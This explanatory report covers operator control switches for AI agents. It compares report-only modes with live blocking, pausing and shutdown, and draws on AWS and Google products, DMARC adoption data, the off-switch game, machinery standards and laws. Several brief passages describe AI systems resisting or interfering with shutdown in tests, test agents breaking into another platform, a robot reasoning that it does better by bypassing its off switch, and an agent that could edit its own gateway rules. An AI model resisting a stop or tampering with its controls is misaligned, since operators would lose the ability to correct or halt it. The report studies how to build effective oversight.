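# Operator control switches for AI systems: report-only modes and live shutdown

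## What an operator control switch is and the modes it can run in

An operator control switch is a mechanism outside an AI system that lets an operator watch the system, block one of its actions, pause it or stop it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does. The best-known example is the kill switch, which halts the system or cuts off something it needs to run, such as its network connection. The idea comes from machinery, and it applies less well to AI. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who says that one big switch shuts off every machine in a factory, while for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

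Most of the recent interest concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to tools such as files, accounts and payment systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the model only outputs a request. If a user asks an agent to send an email, the email goes out only when the program that holds the account executes the model's request. That program is conventional software, so an operator can revoke its credentials or cut its connection regardless of what the model writes.

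This is also why designers keep the switch out of the model's instructions. In experiments that Perez recounts, Schlatter and colleagues put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over the user's messages, and most of the models became more likely to resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

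### From an action to a confirmed stop

Suppose a company's AI agents handle refunds and complete 100,000 runs in a month, where a run is one customer's request from the first message to the last. In 10 of those runs, or one in 10,000, the agent does harm by paying out money against the company's rules, for instance by sending 900 dollars to someone who never placed an order.

In the payment example, the agent has read the customer's message and produced a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number. The call goes to the monitor, the part of the switch that judges whether an action or a run is dangerous. The monitor may be a fixed rule (no refund larger than the order), a second AI model that reads the whole exchange, or a person. It might score the refund as 80 per cent likely to be improper, but the decision to act on that score depends on a threshold somebody chose or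 on a person who reviews it. The actuator then carries out the decision. It could be a gateway that refuses to forward the call or a credential service that cancels the agent's key. The last step is to check that the payment was not sent and that nothing the agent started is still running.

Where in the run this happens matters. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent's working loop into seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. The critical one is "action commit", when the call leaves the system and takes effect outside it. Until then, a switch can block the refund and no money is paid out. Afterwards, the company has to get its money back, which a switch can't do by blocking.

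A company can have one part of this chain and lack another. CrowdStrike, a US security firm, now sells a kill switch for agents. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes a competitor's objection that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." The objection is valid for any actuator without a good monitor.

The last link, checking that the shutdown worked, is the easiest to forget. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a company to confirm that it had carried out a government shutdown order, and the government would then verify this by audit, telemetry or inspection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity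 and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to cover agents working as a team, since a group of OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In the refund company, an agent might halt on command after passing the payment to a second agent.

### Six modes, in order of force

An operator can run this chain with the actuator disconnected, or connect it to actions of very different severity.

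| Mode | What the log holds | Who learns of it | What changes for the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Each action, with no verdict | Whoever reads the log later | Nothing |
| Report-only | Each action, the verdict, and what the switch would have done | Reviewers, by alert or periodic report | Nothing |
| Hold for approval | The proposed action and the approver's answer | An approver, before the action | One run waits |
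| Override | The original action and its replacement | Staff who handle exceptions | One action fails or changes; the run goes on |
| Pause | The time, the reason and the saved state of the run | Staff on duty | One run, or many, freezes and can resume |
| Full stop | Who or what triggered it, and each access it cut | Everyone who depends on the service | All runs end until somebody restarts them |

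Under observe-only, the $900 payment goes out and the log records it like any other payment. The company finds out only when someone reconciles the accounts, and perhaps not even then. Under report-only, the payment also goes out, but the log entry notes that the rule would have blocked it. A reviewer may get an alert within seconds or a report the following Monday. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a commercial version, in which a rule runs against every real request but writes only to the logs.

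Vendors use different names for these modes. AI Agent Assembly's *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode* uses "observe-only" for a setting that evaluates every rule and records each decision it would have made, which this report calls report-only. Readers can check a manual to see whether a switch's setting evaluates actions against the rules or only logs them.

Report-only mode runs the monitor and the decision rule on real traffic but sends nothing to the actuator, so it doesn't test whether a stop would work. Even after a month of accurate reports, the gateway might still let the payment through despite a stop command, or a key might keep working after someone cancels it.

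Hold for approval is the mildest mode that stops the harmful refund before it is paid. OpenAI offers it to developers as a setting on individual tools. In its example, a support agent can propose to cancel an order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the software saves the state of the run so the agent can resume later from the same place. In the refund example, a reviewer sees a 900-dollar refund with no matching order and rejects it. But if the rule holds every refund above 500 dollars, honest customers with expensive orders also have to wait.

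With an override, an operator blocks or replaces one decision while the system keeps running. In *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, a human expert approves or overrides individual decisions, and a fallback returns the system to its earlier state if a decision has already taken effect. Software can also override decisions. One of Tallam's interventions, "modify", rewrites the agent's call before it commits and returns the new version as if it were the original. In the refund example, the gateway rejects the 900 dollars and the agent carries on with the same customer. The override doesn't fix whatever led the agent to the wrong refund, and the mode itself doesn't prevent it from trying two payments of 450 dollars.

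A pause deals with that by freezing the run. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine" that suspends one problematic thread or transaction queue without crashing the agent, so staff can correct the fault and resume. If the pause takes effect before the action commits, the 900 dollars does not move. Pausing the whole queue makes every other customer wait while somebody investigates.

A full stop ends all the runs. For a support agent that pays refunds outside policy, TechTarget suggests that the switch disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and force current sessions into a halted state. CrowdStrike's version terminates the agent, prevents it from launching again and cuts its access to the company's network, although DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* notes that for now it stops execution at a gateway, with termination on the machine planned next. A stop that comes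 in time prevents the harmful refund, but it also blocks all other requests. At 100,000 runs a month, one day of full stop turns away about 3,300 requests, nearly all of them harmless. It may also interrupt a refund halfway, leaving the customer's account marked as paid with no money sent. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU AI Act, accordingly describes a stop button that halts a high-risk system "in a safe state", meaning that the system does no further harm and can be left that way. The same article also covers milder powers, including monitoring the system and overriding or reversing a single output.

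### Who pulls the switch, and what happens when it breaks

Either a person or a rule can trigger any of the live modes. An authorised administrator triggers CrowdStrike's switch manually. TechTarget's "circuit breakers" halt an agent automatically, for example when its spending passes a limit. TechTarget treats the manual button as a last resort for faults that the automatic responses miss, and the button usually shuts everything down at once.

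Many arrangements mix the two. Under hold for approval, a rule picks out the refund and a person decides whether it goes through. Anthropic has made its coding agent, Claude Code, more automatic with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model trained or prompted to sort actions into safe and unsafe) handles approvals that users would otherwise give by hand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself first and then call a person.

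The switch can also break. If the refund company's monitor crashes, a fail-open switch lets the agents keep paying refunds unchecked, while a fail-closed switch holds every refund until someone repairs the monitor. TechTarget warns that a network fault between switch and agent can leave a malfunctioning agent running, and advises designers to lock or limit the agent whenever the link drops. Tallam's architecture is fail-closed throughout, so an action proceeds only if every relevant layer carries out its part. Nitzberg described to Hall a hardware version in which each data-centre chip must receive a "keep-alive" signal every minute for the system to operate.

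Failing closed is the safer setting against a rogue agent, but it means that the refund service goes down whenever the switch does. Report-only mode always fails open, because its rules never block anything even when they work. When a company moves a rule from report-only to live control, a switch failure can therefore take down its service, which could not have happened during the trial period.

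### False stops, missed stops and the choice of a first mode

A false stop halts something harmless, while a missed stop is a failure to halt something harmful. Perez finds both in a very simple switch, the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the button. He died ten days later. False stops are also possible, because anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

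An operator who wants fewer false stops must usually accept more misses, and vice versa. gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of both for auto mode. The first stage of the classifier wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user intended. The full pipeline reduced false stops to 0.4 per cent but missed 17 per cent of the overeager actions.

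If those rates held for refunds, with one payment call in each run, the first stage alone would wrongly stop about 8,500 harmless runs a month and miss fewer than one of the ten harmful ones. The full pipeline would wrongly stop about 400 and miss one or two. That is still close to fifty false stops for each bad refund caught, because bad refunds are so rare. The rates are uncertain for refunds because they come from coding work, and 52 examples leave the true miss rate anywhere between roughly 9 and 30 per cent.

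Report-only mode produces no false stops, but it also lets all ten harmful refunds through every month, however good the monitor is, unless someone reads the alert and intervenes another way.

People disagree about which mode a new switch should start in, and products have different defaults. A new rule in AWS's product is active unless the customer chooses otherwise, whereas Wazuh, a maker of security software, starts its product in monitoring and calls enforcement "something you decide, never a default." *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) offers a test for which controls should act live. The event must be visible before it takes effect, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the intervention must be tolerable in practice, and reviewing the event afterwards must be too late to help. A cap on refunds easily meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the other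 two depends on how long customers will tolerate waiting and how often the company can recover its money. Before changing the mode, the company would also need to know whether its reports predict what the live rule will do, whether its staff act on alerts in time, and whether the actuator works.

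## The case for reporting first

The people who write a rule for an AI agent know which harm they want to prevent, but they usually know much less about the ordinary work the rule will affect. Suppose the refund company forbids its agents to pay back more than the price of the order. That rule would also block legitimate refunds, such as one that includes return postage or a single payment for two orders. Real traffic contains such cases from the first day, but the rule writers' own tests are unlikely to include them, because if the writers had thought of them they would have written the rule differently.

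A rule that misjudges 1 per cent of the company's harmless runs turns away about 1,000 customers a month to stop at most ten bad refunds. The customers complain, the support staff pass the complaints on, and somebody turns the rule off, so it no longer stops any bad refunds. The strongest reason to report first is that the operator can lose the use of the switch after a bad launch.

A rough calculation suggests that a two-week trial in report-only mode lets about five bad refunds through. If the company goes live at once, and a bad launch leads it to abandon the rule for six months, about 60 go through. The trial therefore prevents more bad refunds than it lets through, on average, if the chance of such a launch is above one in twelve, even without counting the customers turned away. This assumes that the trial removes the risk and that the company can absorb five more bad refunds. The calculation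 would not hold for an agent whose first mistake does irreparable damage.

### How AgentCore tests a rule on live traffic

AWS has built this approach into AgentCore Policy, which checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway before they run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* announced a preview of the product in December 2025, with a sample rule that lets an authorised agent pay refunds only below 200 dollars. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write such rules in plain English, which the product converts into Cedar, a language for access rules.

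A policy engine checks each tool call against its rules and allows the call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. A company that attaches a new engine and forgets to permit order lookups will therefore block every lookup. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a hands-on test of the preview, reproduces this kind of error. The engine denied a tool call because no rule applied to it.

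To avoid that, a customer can put the whole engine into LOG_ONLY mode when attaching it to the gateway. The engine then evaluates every call and records its decision, but the gateway lets every call through. A separate setting, also called LOG_ONLY, applies to a single policy (AWS's word for a rule). It suits a later stage, when the customer already enforces some rules and wants to try a new one.

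The engine's setting takes precedence, so an engine in LOG_ONLY mode blocks nothing, even under a policy whose own mode is ACTIVE. The labels are easy to confuse. In AWS's sample listing, a policy in LOG_ONLY mode also has the status ACTIVE, apparently because the policy exists and is running. Anyone who wants to know whether a rule can stop a refund has to check both the policy's enforcement mode and the engine's mode at the gateway.

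Suppose the company already enforces a cap of 1,000 dollars and tries out a cap of 500 dollars in LOG_ONLY mode.

| Refund | Live cap of $1,000 | Trial cap of $500 | What happens | Count for the trial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Allows it | Allows it | The money goes out | None |
| $900 | Allows it | Would block it | The money goes out | One match, one decision flip |
| $1,200 | Blocks it | Would block it | No money moves | One match |

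A match means the trial rule applied to the call. A decision flip means the outcome would have been different if the trial rule had been live, so refunds that a live rule already blocks don't count as flips. AWS compares each trial rule with the live rules but not with other trial rules. If two trial rules would both block the $900 refund, each records a flip, and adding their totals would count that refund twice.

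AWS calls the number of flips the key signal for promotion, and treats a sustained zero as a sign that the rule will not block current traffic. That test suits a rule against something that should never happen, but it is too simple for the refund company. Ten bad refunds already go through each month, and a rule with no flips would stop none of them. The company should hope for about ten flips a month and have somebody read each one. Even a good set of flips can't show how agents will react once the rule starts refusing them.

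A zero can also come from missing data. AWS emits a separate metric when it has only partly evaluated the trial rules, and it advises customers to set an alarm in case this persists. When Classmethod tested the engine-wide mode, it could not tell allowed calls from denied ones in the ordinary logs, so it turned to traces, which record each request in more detail. A company that leaves traces off might run its agents for a month and have little to review.

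### Choosing a threshold and going live

A cap on refunds needs no judgement, but other rules depend on a score. Since June 2026, AWS customers have been able to use Guardrails, the company's filters for harmful content and leaks of sensitive information, in their policies (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A filter returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the operator has to choose the score at which the rule blocks, balancing false stops against missed ones.

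AWS suggests that operators start with a guessed threshold such as 0.7, leave the rule in LOG_ONLY mode for days or weeks, and then look at the scores from their own traffic. An operator with labelled examples can calculate the precision (the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked) and recall (the share of bad requests that the rule blocks) for each possible threshold. Without labels, AWS recommends reading samples of requests with high, middling and low scores and classifying them by hand. In its worked example, the operator starts enforcing the rule with a threshold of 0.65.

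Hand sampling works much better for high scores than for low ones. If 90,000 harmless refunds and one bad one score below 0.2, a reviewer who reads 200 of them has about a 1 in 450 chance of finding the bad one. The company could measure recall better by planting bad requests of its own.

AWS's instructions are also unclear about whether the log includes low scores. AWS defines the metric as the score for a policy that matched, which would exclude everything below the threshold, but it also tells customers to sample scores near zero. An operator can avoid this problem by setting the trial threshold close to zero, but the flip count then becomes meaningless.

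An operator promotes a rule with a single change, from LOG_ONLY to ACTIVE, which takes effect within a few seconds. The rule keeps its name and text unless the operator edits them. Demotion works the same way in reverse. If the new cap misfires, staff can return it to LOG_ONLY and keep collecting evidence about it, which they would lose by deleting the rule.

### Google's version and the older software behind it

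Google's Model Armor screens text entering and leaving a language model. Its "inspect only" setting logs a violation and lets the text through, while "inspect and block" also returns a verdict that the text should be blocked. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises customers to start with inspect only, study the logs, adjust the filters and then switch. It warns that inspect only is useful only if the customer has turned on Google's logging service.

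AWS lets an operator test one rule while others are live, whereas Google attaches the setting to a template, which is a bundle of filters and thresholds, and to minimum settings for a whole project. Google also offers three confidence bands instead of a number. Where uninterrupted service matters most, it recommends the strictest band, which flags only near-certain violations. In blocking mode, the application that called Model Armor has to carry out the verdict, so if a company's program doesn't act on verdicts, moving from inspect only to inspect and block will change nothing for its users.

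Both companies recommend a trial, but neither makes it the default. Google Cloud's reference for a beta version of its software says that an unspecified setting means inspect and block, and new AWS rules also start out live. A customer who doesn't choose a setting gets live blocking at a threshold that nobody has tested on their traffic.

Most of this design comes from older security software. Content Security Policy, a web standard, lets a site tell browsers where its pages may load scripts from. If the site sends its policy in a report-only header, the browser reports each violation to the site but loads the script anyway. A site can send an enforced policy and a report-only one together to test a stricter policy while still enforcing the old one. SELinux, which limits what programs on a Linux machine may do, has a permissive mode that logs forbidden actions but allows them. Administrators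 can apply it to the whole machine or to one type of process, much as AgentCore's customers can apply report-only mode to the engine or to a single policy.

Permissive mode also speeds up testing. Under enforcement, a program often stops when it is denied access, so testers tend to find one missing permission at a time. In permissive mode, the program keeps running and the log records the other missing permissions too.

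### When the trial never ends

The main objection to reporting first is that a machine in permissive mode works, so its administrator has little reason to come back and turn on enforcement. Products for AI agents are too new to show how often a trial becomes permanent, but report-only modes have a longer record in email.

Anybody can send an email with someone else's domain in the sender's address. DMARC, an email standard, lets a domain's owner ask receiving mail servers to reject messages that fail an authenticity check, quarantine them (usually in the spam folder) or take no action. The owner can also ask for reports. Asking for reports but no action is a report-only mode. It is a sensible place to start, because legitimate messages, such as a company newsletter sent by an outside firm, may fail the check until somebody corrects the settings.

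Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 51.2 per cent of the valid DMARC records gave recipients no protection, and 19,625 domains were in DMARC's report-only mode. Eight months later, 968 of those had moved to rejecting all forged mail and 1,257 to marking it all as spam, about 11 per cent in total. At that pace, half of the group would take nearly four years to move. It may take longer, since the keenest owners probably go first.

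Other counts differ with the sample and the definition. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record among the top million in July 2026, of which 46.9 per cent enforced any policy. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Chenard (2026), in *State of DMARC 2026*, puts monitoring lower, at 36.0 per cent of the domains with a record in a top-100,000 list. Länge and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they also count a domain as unprotected when only its subdomains lack protection. The stalled share is therefore between a third and a little over half, although a single snapshot can't show whether a domain started monitoring last week or stalled there years ago.

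Many of these domains are not running a useful trial, because they receive no reports. Berezin found 58,064 domains that publish the same minimal record, with no action and no address for reports, and another 32,682 whose record differs only by a missing semicolon. The Internet Society found that 20.7 per cent of the DMARC publishers in its study gave no address for the regular summary reports.

Berezin traces the habit to 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC from bulk senders but accepted a record that specifies no action, so owners published that record and went no further. The same could happen with AI agents if a regulator or an insurer asks whether a company has a control switch and counts report-only mode as a yes.

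One of Berezin's readers, who runs mail servers for his family, described another way to stall. He had considered quarantine but feared it would worsen his delivery problems, and he had no time to process the reports that might have shown whether it would.

DMARC is a closer match for an AI agent whose mistakes mainly hurt outsiders than for the refund company's agent. When a domain owner tolerates forged mail, much of the damage falls on the people who receive it. The refund company, however, loses its own money, so it has a reason to finish the trial.

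The scans also provide some evidence for reporting first. Among the most common paths that Länge and colleagues list, 1,307 domains went straight from no record to quarantine or rejection, and 344 of them, about a quarter, later went back to no record. About 1,300 domains went from monitoring to quarantine, and only 80 of those returned to monitoring. Länge and colleagues suspect that domains backed out of quarantine because of too many false positives, though the scans can't show motives. Some domains counted as going back to no record may only have gone offline, since the scans treat an unreachable domain as one without a record. But that can't explain most of the gap, because new monitoring records rarely disappeared.

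But about three-quarters of the domains that enforced at once were enforcing at the end, compared with 11 per cent of those that began the period in monitoring. On protection alone, enforcing at once did better. The groups aren't alike, since a domain that sends hardly any mail can reject forgeries at no risk, and the monitoring group includes records that their owners abandoned long ago. But domains new to monitoring were also slow to enforce. Of those that began monitoring with reports during the study, 984 were still monitoring at the end and 69 had moved to quarantine. Reporting first seems to prevent retreats, but it protects few people unless something forces owners to end the trial.

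### Deciding beforehand how the trial ends

The usual reply is that an operator should set an end date, a named owner and written criteria for promotion before the trial begins. There is less evidence for this reply than for the objection. The closest evidence comes from government email. *Mail Check*, a British service, collects and interprets DMARC reports for public bodies, and *The Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that many people credit it with the fast spread of DMARC across the British government. The paper recommends a similar service for Chile's vital operators, along with a Dutch practice called "comply or explain", under which an operator must either certify that it meets the baseline or publish its reasons for falling short. It predicts that its measures would reduce the share of operators with a gap from 98.3 per cent to below 10 per cent within three years. This forecast covers the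 whole package, so it can't show what a deadline or an owner would achieve alone.

The refund company could apply the same principle to the trial's end date. On day 30 it would enable the new rule, rewrite it or drop it, and anyone who wanted to extend the trial would have to give a written reason. AWS describes a typical lifecycle of observing a rule and then promoting it, but mentions no expiry date, so the company has to set its own. One person should own the decision and answer for both complaints from blocked customers and money lost to bad refunds, because someone who hears only the complaints is likely to keep delaying.

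Suppose the company can tolerate 50 false stops a month, or one in 2,000 refunds. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials has a true rate below 3/*n* with about 95 per cent confidence. A trial of 6,000 refunds without a harmless flip would therefore be enough, and the company handles that many in two days. But two days may not include the end of the month or a holiday sale, when refunds look different, so the length of the trial should depend more on the company's calendar than on the statistics. A month's trial with a reviewer reading every flip would be reasonable, and the rule being tested would pass if fewer than 50 of the flips were harmless refunds.

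Thirty days would bring only about ten bad refunds, which is too few to estimate the rule's miss rate. The company could add 30 staged ones. If the rule flags all 30, its miss rate for refunds of that kind is probably below 10 per cent. Because the rule blocks nothing yet, the agents will pay out the staged refunds, so the money should go to accounts the company owns. The criteria also need a limit on incomplete evaluations, or missing data could look like a low number of flips.

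The company also needs a criterion for demoting the rule. It might let staff return the rule to LOG_ONLY mode if the rule blocks more than 20 harmless refunds in a day, as long as doing so starts a new trial with its own end date.

An owner who still hesitates on day 30 can promote the rule partway, as domain owners can with the email standard DMARC. Domain owners used to be able to apply their policy to a percentage of messages, but Länge and colleagues advise against this because an attacker can get round it by sending more mail. The new version of the standard, *DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026), removed that setting. Domain owners can now use a test flag to ask receivers to apply the next milder policy, so that a message due for rejection goes to quarantine (PowerDMARC, *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*). The refund company could similarly hold every flagged refund for a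 person's approval. If it blocked a random quarter of them instead, an agent or a fraudster could keep trying until a payment went through.

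## The case for a live stop from the first day

The refund company can afford a two-week trial in report-only mode because it would lose only about five bad refunds, and it may get some of that money back. But suppose the company has another agent that merges duplicate customer accounts, and this agent deletes the whole customer table and its backups. A report-only switch would log the deletion with the correct verdict but would not stop it, and the company would lose its customer records.

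A switch that only reports can't prevent the first harm. Its reports help the operator only with later actions, and for some agents the first bad action is the one that matters. A longer trial doesn't solve this. A month of traffic contains enough harmless actions for the operator to estimate the rate of false stops well, but harmful actions may be too rare to appear. By the rule of three, a month of 100,000 runs without a deletion shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to three deletions a month on average.

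The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how late an operator can find out what its agents did. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own live defence, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own test agents four days later.

### What a live switch is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quantifies the argument with a simple model. A robot has an available action whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or presses the off switch, which yields zero.

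Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. If the robot acts unchecked, the expected value is 9.5 − 5, or 4.5. Report-only mode gives the same 4.5, because the action still goes ahead. If a person who never makes mistakes can block the action whenever it would be worth −100, the expected value rises to 9.5.

Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, the expected value is

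0.95 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.05 × 100 × *e* = 9.5 − 14.5*e*.

| Arrangement | Expected value per action |
|---|---|
| No switch, or report-only | 4.5 |
| Live switch, no errors | 9.5 |
| Live switch, wrong 10% of the time | 8.05 |
| Live switch, wrong 50% of the time | 2.25 |

The live switch beats report-only mode as long as *e* is below about 0.34, so a reviewer could get three decisions in ten wrong and still do more good than harm.

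Only false stops can make a live switch worse than a report-only one, because a report-only switch already misses every stop it should make. With the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode, the action would be worth about 8.4 under the first stage alone and about 8.6 under the full pipeline.

A switch must be much more accurate for refunds, because bad ones are so rare. Suppose each honest refund is worth five dollars to the company, a wrong stop loses only that five dollars, and one run in 10,000 loses 900 dollars. A switch with the same error rate on good and bad refunds then saves more than it costs only if that rate is below 1.8 per cent. The first stage of auto mode would cost the company about 34,000 dollars a month more than it saved, while the full pipeline would save about 5,500 dollars more than it cost. If a bad payment could cost 25,000 dollars, however, the company could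 tolerate a switch that was wrong a third of the time. The case for going live at once therefore depends mostly on how much a single bad action can cost.

On the first day an operator doesn't know *e*. In the example with +10 and −100, suppose the switch is either good, with an error rate of 5 per cent, or no better than a coin toss. Running the good switch live gains about 4.3 per action over report-only mode, and running the bad one live loses about 2.3. Going live without a trial therefore has the higher expected value unless the chance that the switch is bad exceeds roughly two in three.

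The refund threshold of one in twelve was much lower because it was based on the assumption that a bad launch would make the company abandon the rule for six months. An operator who can correct a live rule after a bad week instead of abandoning it has much less reason to wait.

### Whether the system would leave the switch alone

The calculation so far assumes that the switch works when someone presses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead asked whether a robot that could disable its off switch would have a reason to do so.

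If the human never errs, the robot has no reason to disable its off switch. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. When the human blocks an action, the robot learns that the action was bad, so waiting for the human's decision can only help. The benefit of waiting is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. In the example these are 9.5 and 5, so the robot gains 5 by leaving the switch alone, which is also what the switch is worth to the human. The benefit is zero only if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad.

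It matters that the human's choice depends on the action. If the switch went off at random, like a power cut, the robot would learn nothing from it and could always do at least as well by deciding for itself.

The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the robot is certain that an action is worth +10, and the human wrongly blocks one good action in ten, asking loses 1 on average, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot could be just as certain when it was wrong.

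They also study a person who errs less often when more is at stake. This person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β set to 10, the person in the example blocks 27 per cent of good actions but allows fewer than one bad action in 20,000, and the value is still about 6.9. This assumption is generous for the refund company, because a fraudulent request may look just like an ordinary one, and the reviewer can't take more care over a case without seeing that it is dangerous.

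*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in how certain the robot should be. A robot that is too confident, and accounts for human mistakes, has less reason to allow the stop, while too much uncertainty makes it consult the human so often that it is of little use.

No operator can assume that a commercial AI agent strikes this balance. The robot in the game aims to serve the human's interests and knows how uncertain it is about them. A company that rents a language model has no way to confirm that the model does either. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. The problem has been rare in practice, since Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop among 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. However, only about a tenth of those incidents involved highly autonomous systems.

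### Why the stop belongs outside the agent's reasoning

The practical answer is to build a switch that works whatever the agent would prefer. Principle 8 of the Singapore Consensus, on interruptibility, advises keeping the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point.

In the refund agent's loop, the model reads a message, decides what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. A credential service that cancels the agent's key is outside this loop, unlike an instruction telling the model to stop when a supervisor says so.

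Separate software isn't enough if the agent can change it. Suppose the refund company runs its gateway on the same server as the agent and gives the agent an administrator's account so it can install tools. The agent could then edit the gateway's rules or restart the gateway with the old key, perhaps while trying to fix what looked like a network fault. To prevent this, the company has to run the gateway under an account the agent can't use. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, recommends this kind of separation for kill switches. Huawei applies the same idea to its HarmonyOS operating system, where agents may not disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

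Under Principle 8, developers build the mechanism, and the companies that deploy agents decide what should trigger it, in proportion to the danger. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in must also be able to reverse what the agent did there. A refund company that rents its agent from a supplier should settle in the contract who cancels the keys and who recovers the money, since it may not control either.

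### Emergency stops on machines and trading systems

Engineers settled much of this question for machinery long ago. Perez traces one precedent to 1893, when the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Today, the international standard ISO 13850 requires a machine's emergency stop to be available in every operating mode and to override all other functions. An emergency stop that only wrote to a log would not meet the standard, even on the machine's first day of use. One human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must then hold until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine.

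A companion standard for electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens on a machine | Nearest equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off at once | The company cancels all keys immediately, even halfway through a refund |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The agent's software completes or reverses the current refund, then the company cancels the keys |
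| 2 | The machine brakes under power and the power stays on | The agent pauses but keeps its keys |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on whether an immediate loss of power would be dangerous, as it could be for a robot arm holding a heavy load. Category 2 is acceptable for ordinary stops but not for emergencies, because the machine could start moving again. By the same reasoning, a pause that leaves an agent with working keys isn't an emergency stop.

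This precedent shows that a person should be able to stop a system from the first day, but not that an untested rule should. The emergency button is a manual control, and ISO 13850 treats it as an addition to guards and other safety measures, never as a substitute for them. A company can have a working stop button and still run its automatic refund rules in report-only mode, which would meet the machinery standard's requirement and satisfy most of the case for a trial.

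EU rules for algorithmic trading go further. Article 12 of RTS 6, a set of technical standards, requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues where it trades. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one faulty program without cancelling everyone else's orders. The function can't undo trades that have already been executed.

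Trading firms also need controls that act automatically. RTS 6 requires price limits that block or cancel orders outside a set range, and caps on order size. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must also set limits on things such as the number and value of its orders and the number of venues it trades on, so these limits are live from the start.

The same rules require firms to test their algorithms first in an environment separate from live trading. This requirement weakens the comparison with an AI agent whose operator has done no testing, but it also suggests how an operator could skip a live trial. The refund company could replay last month's requests through a copy of its system, correct the obvious mistakes, and then start enforcing the rule. That may be enough for a cap that blocks only very large payments.

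Many AI systems have no working stop. Among the highly autonomous systems in Perez's incident data, 35 cases lacked a stop that was possible, and in 30 of them somebody would have had to build the technology. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The classification by autonomy is also the least reliable in the data. Still, a legal right to stop an agent does little good if nobody has built a way to do it.

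### What existing laws require

Rules on AI seldom require a way to stop a system. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. He counted any public power to order a halt, private duty to carry one out, or duty to build in the ability to stop.

| Instrument | What it provides |
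|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers must build a stop into high-risk systems; companies using them must suspend use if they see a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Central government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can require suspension or recall |
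| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
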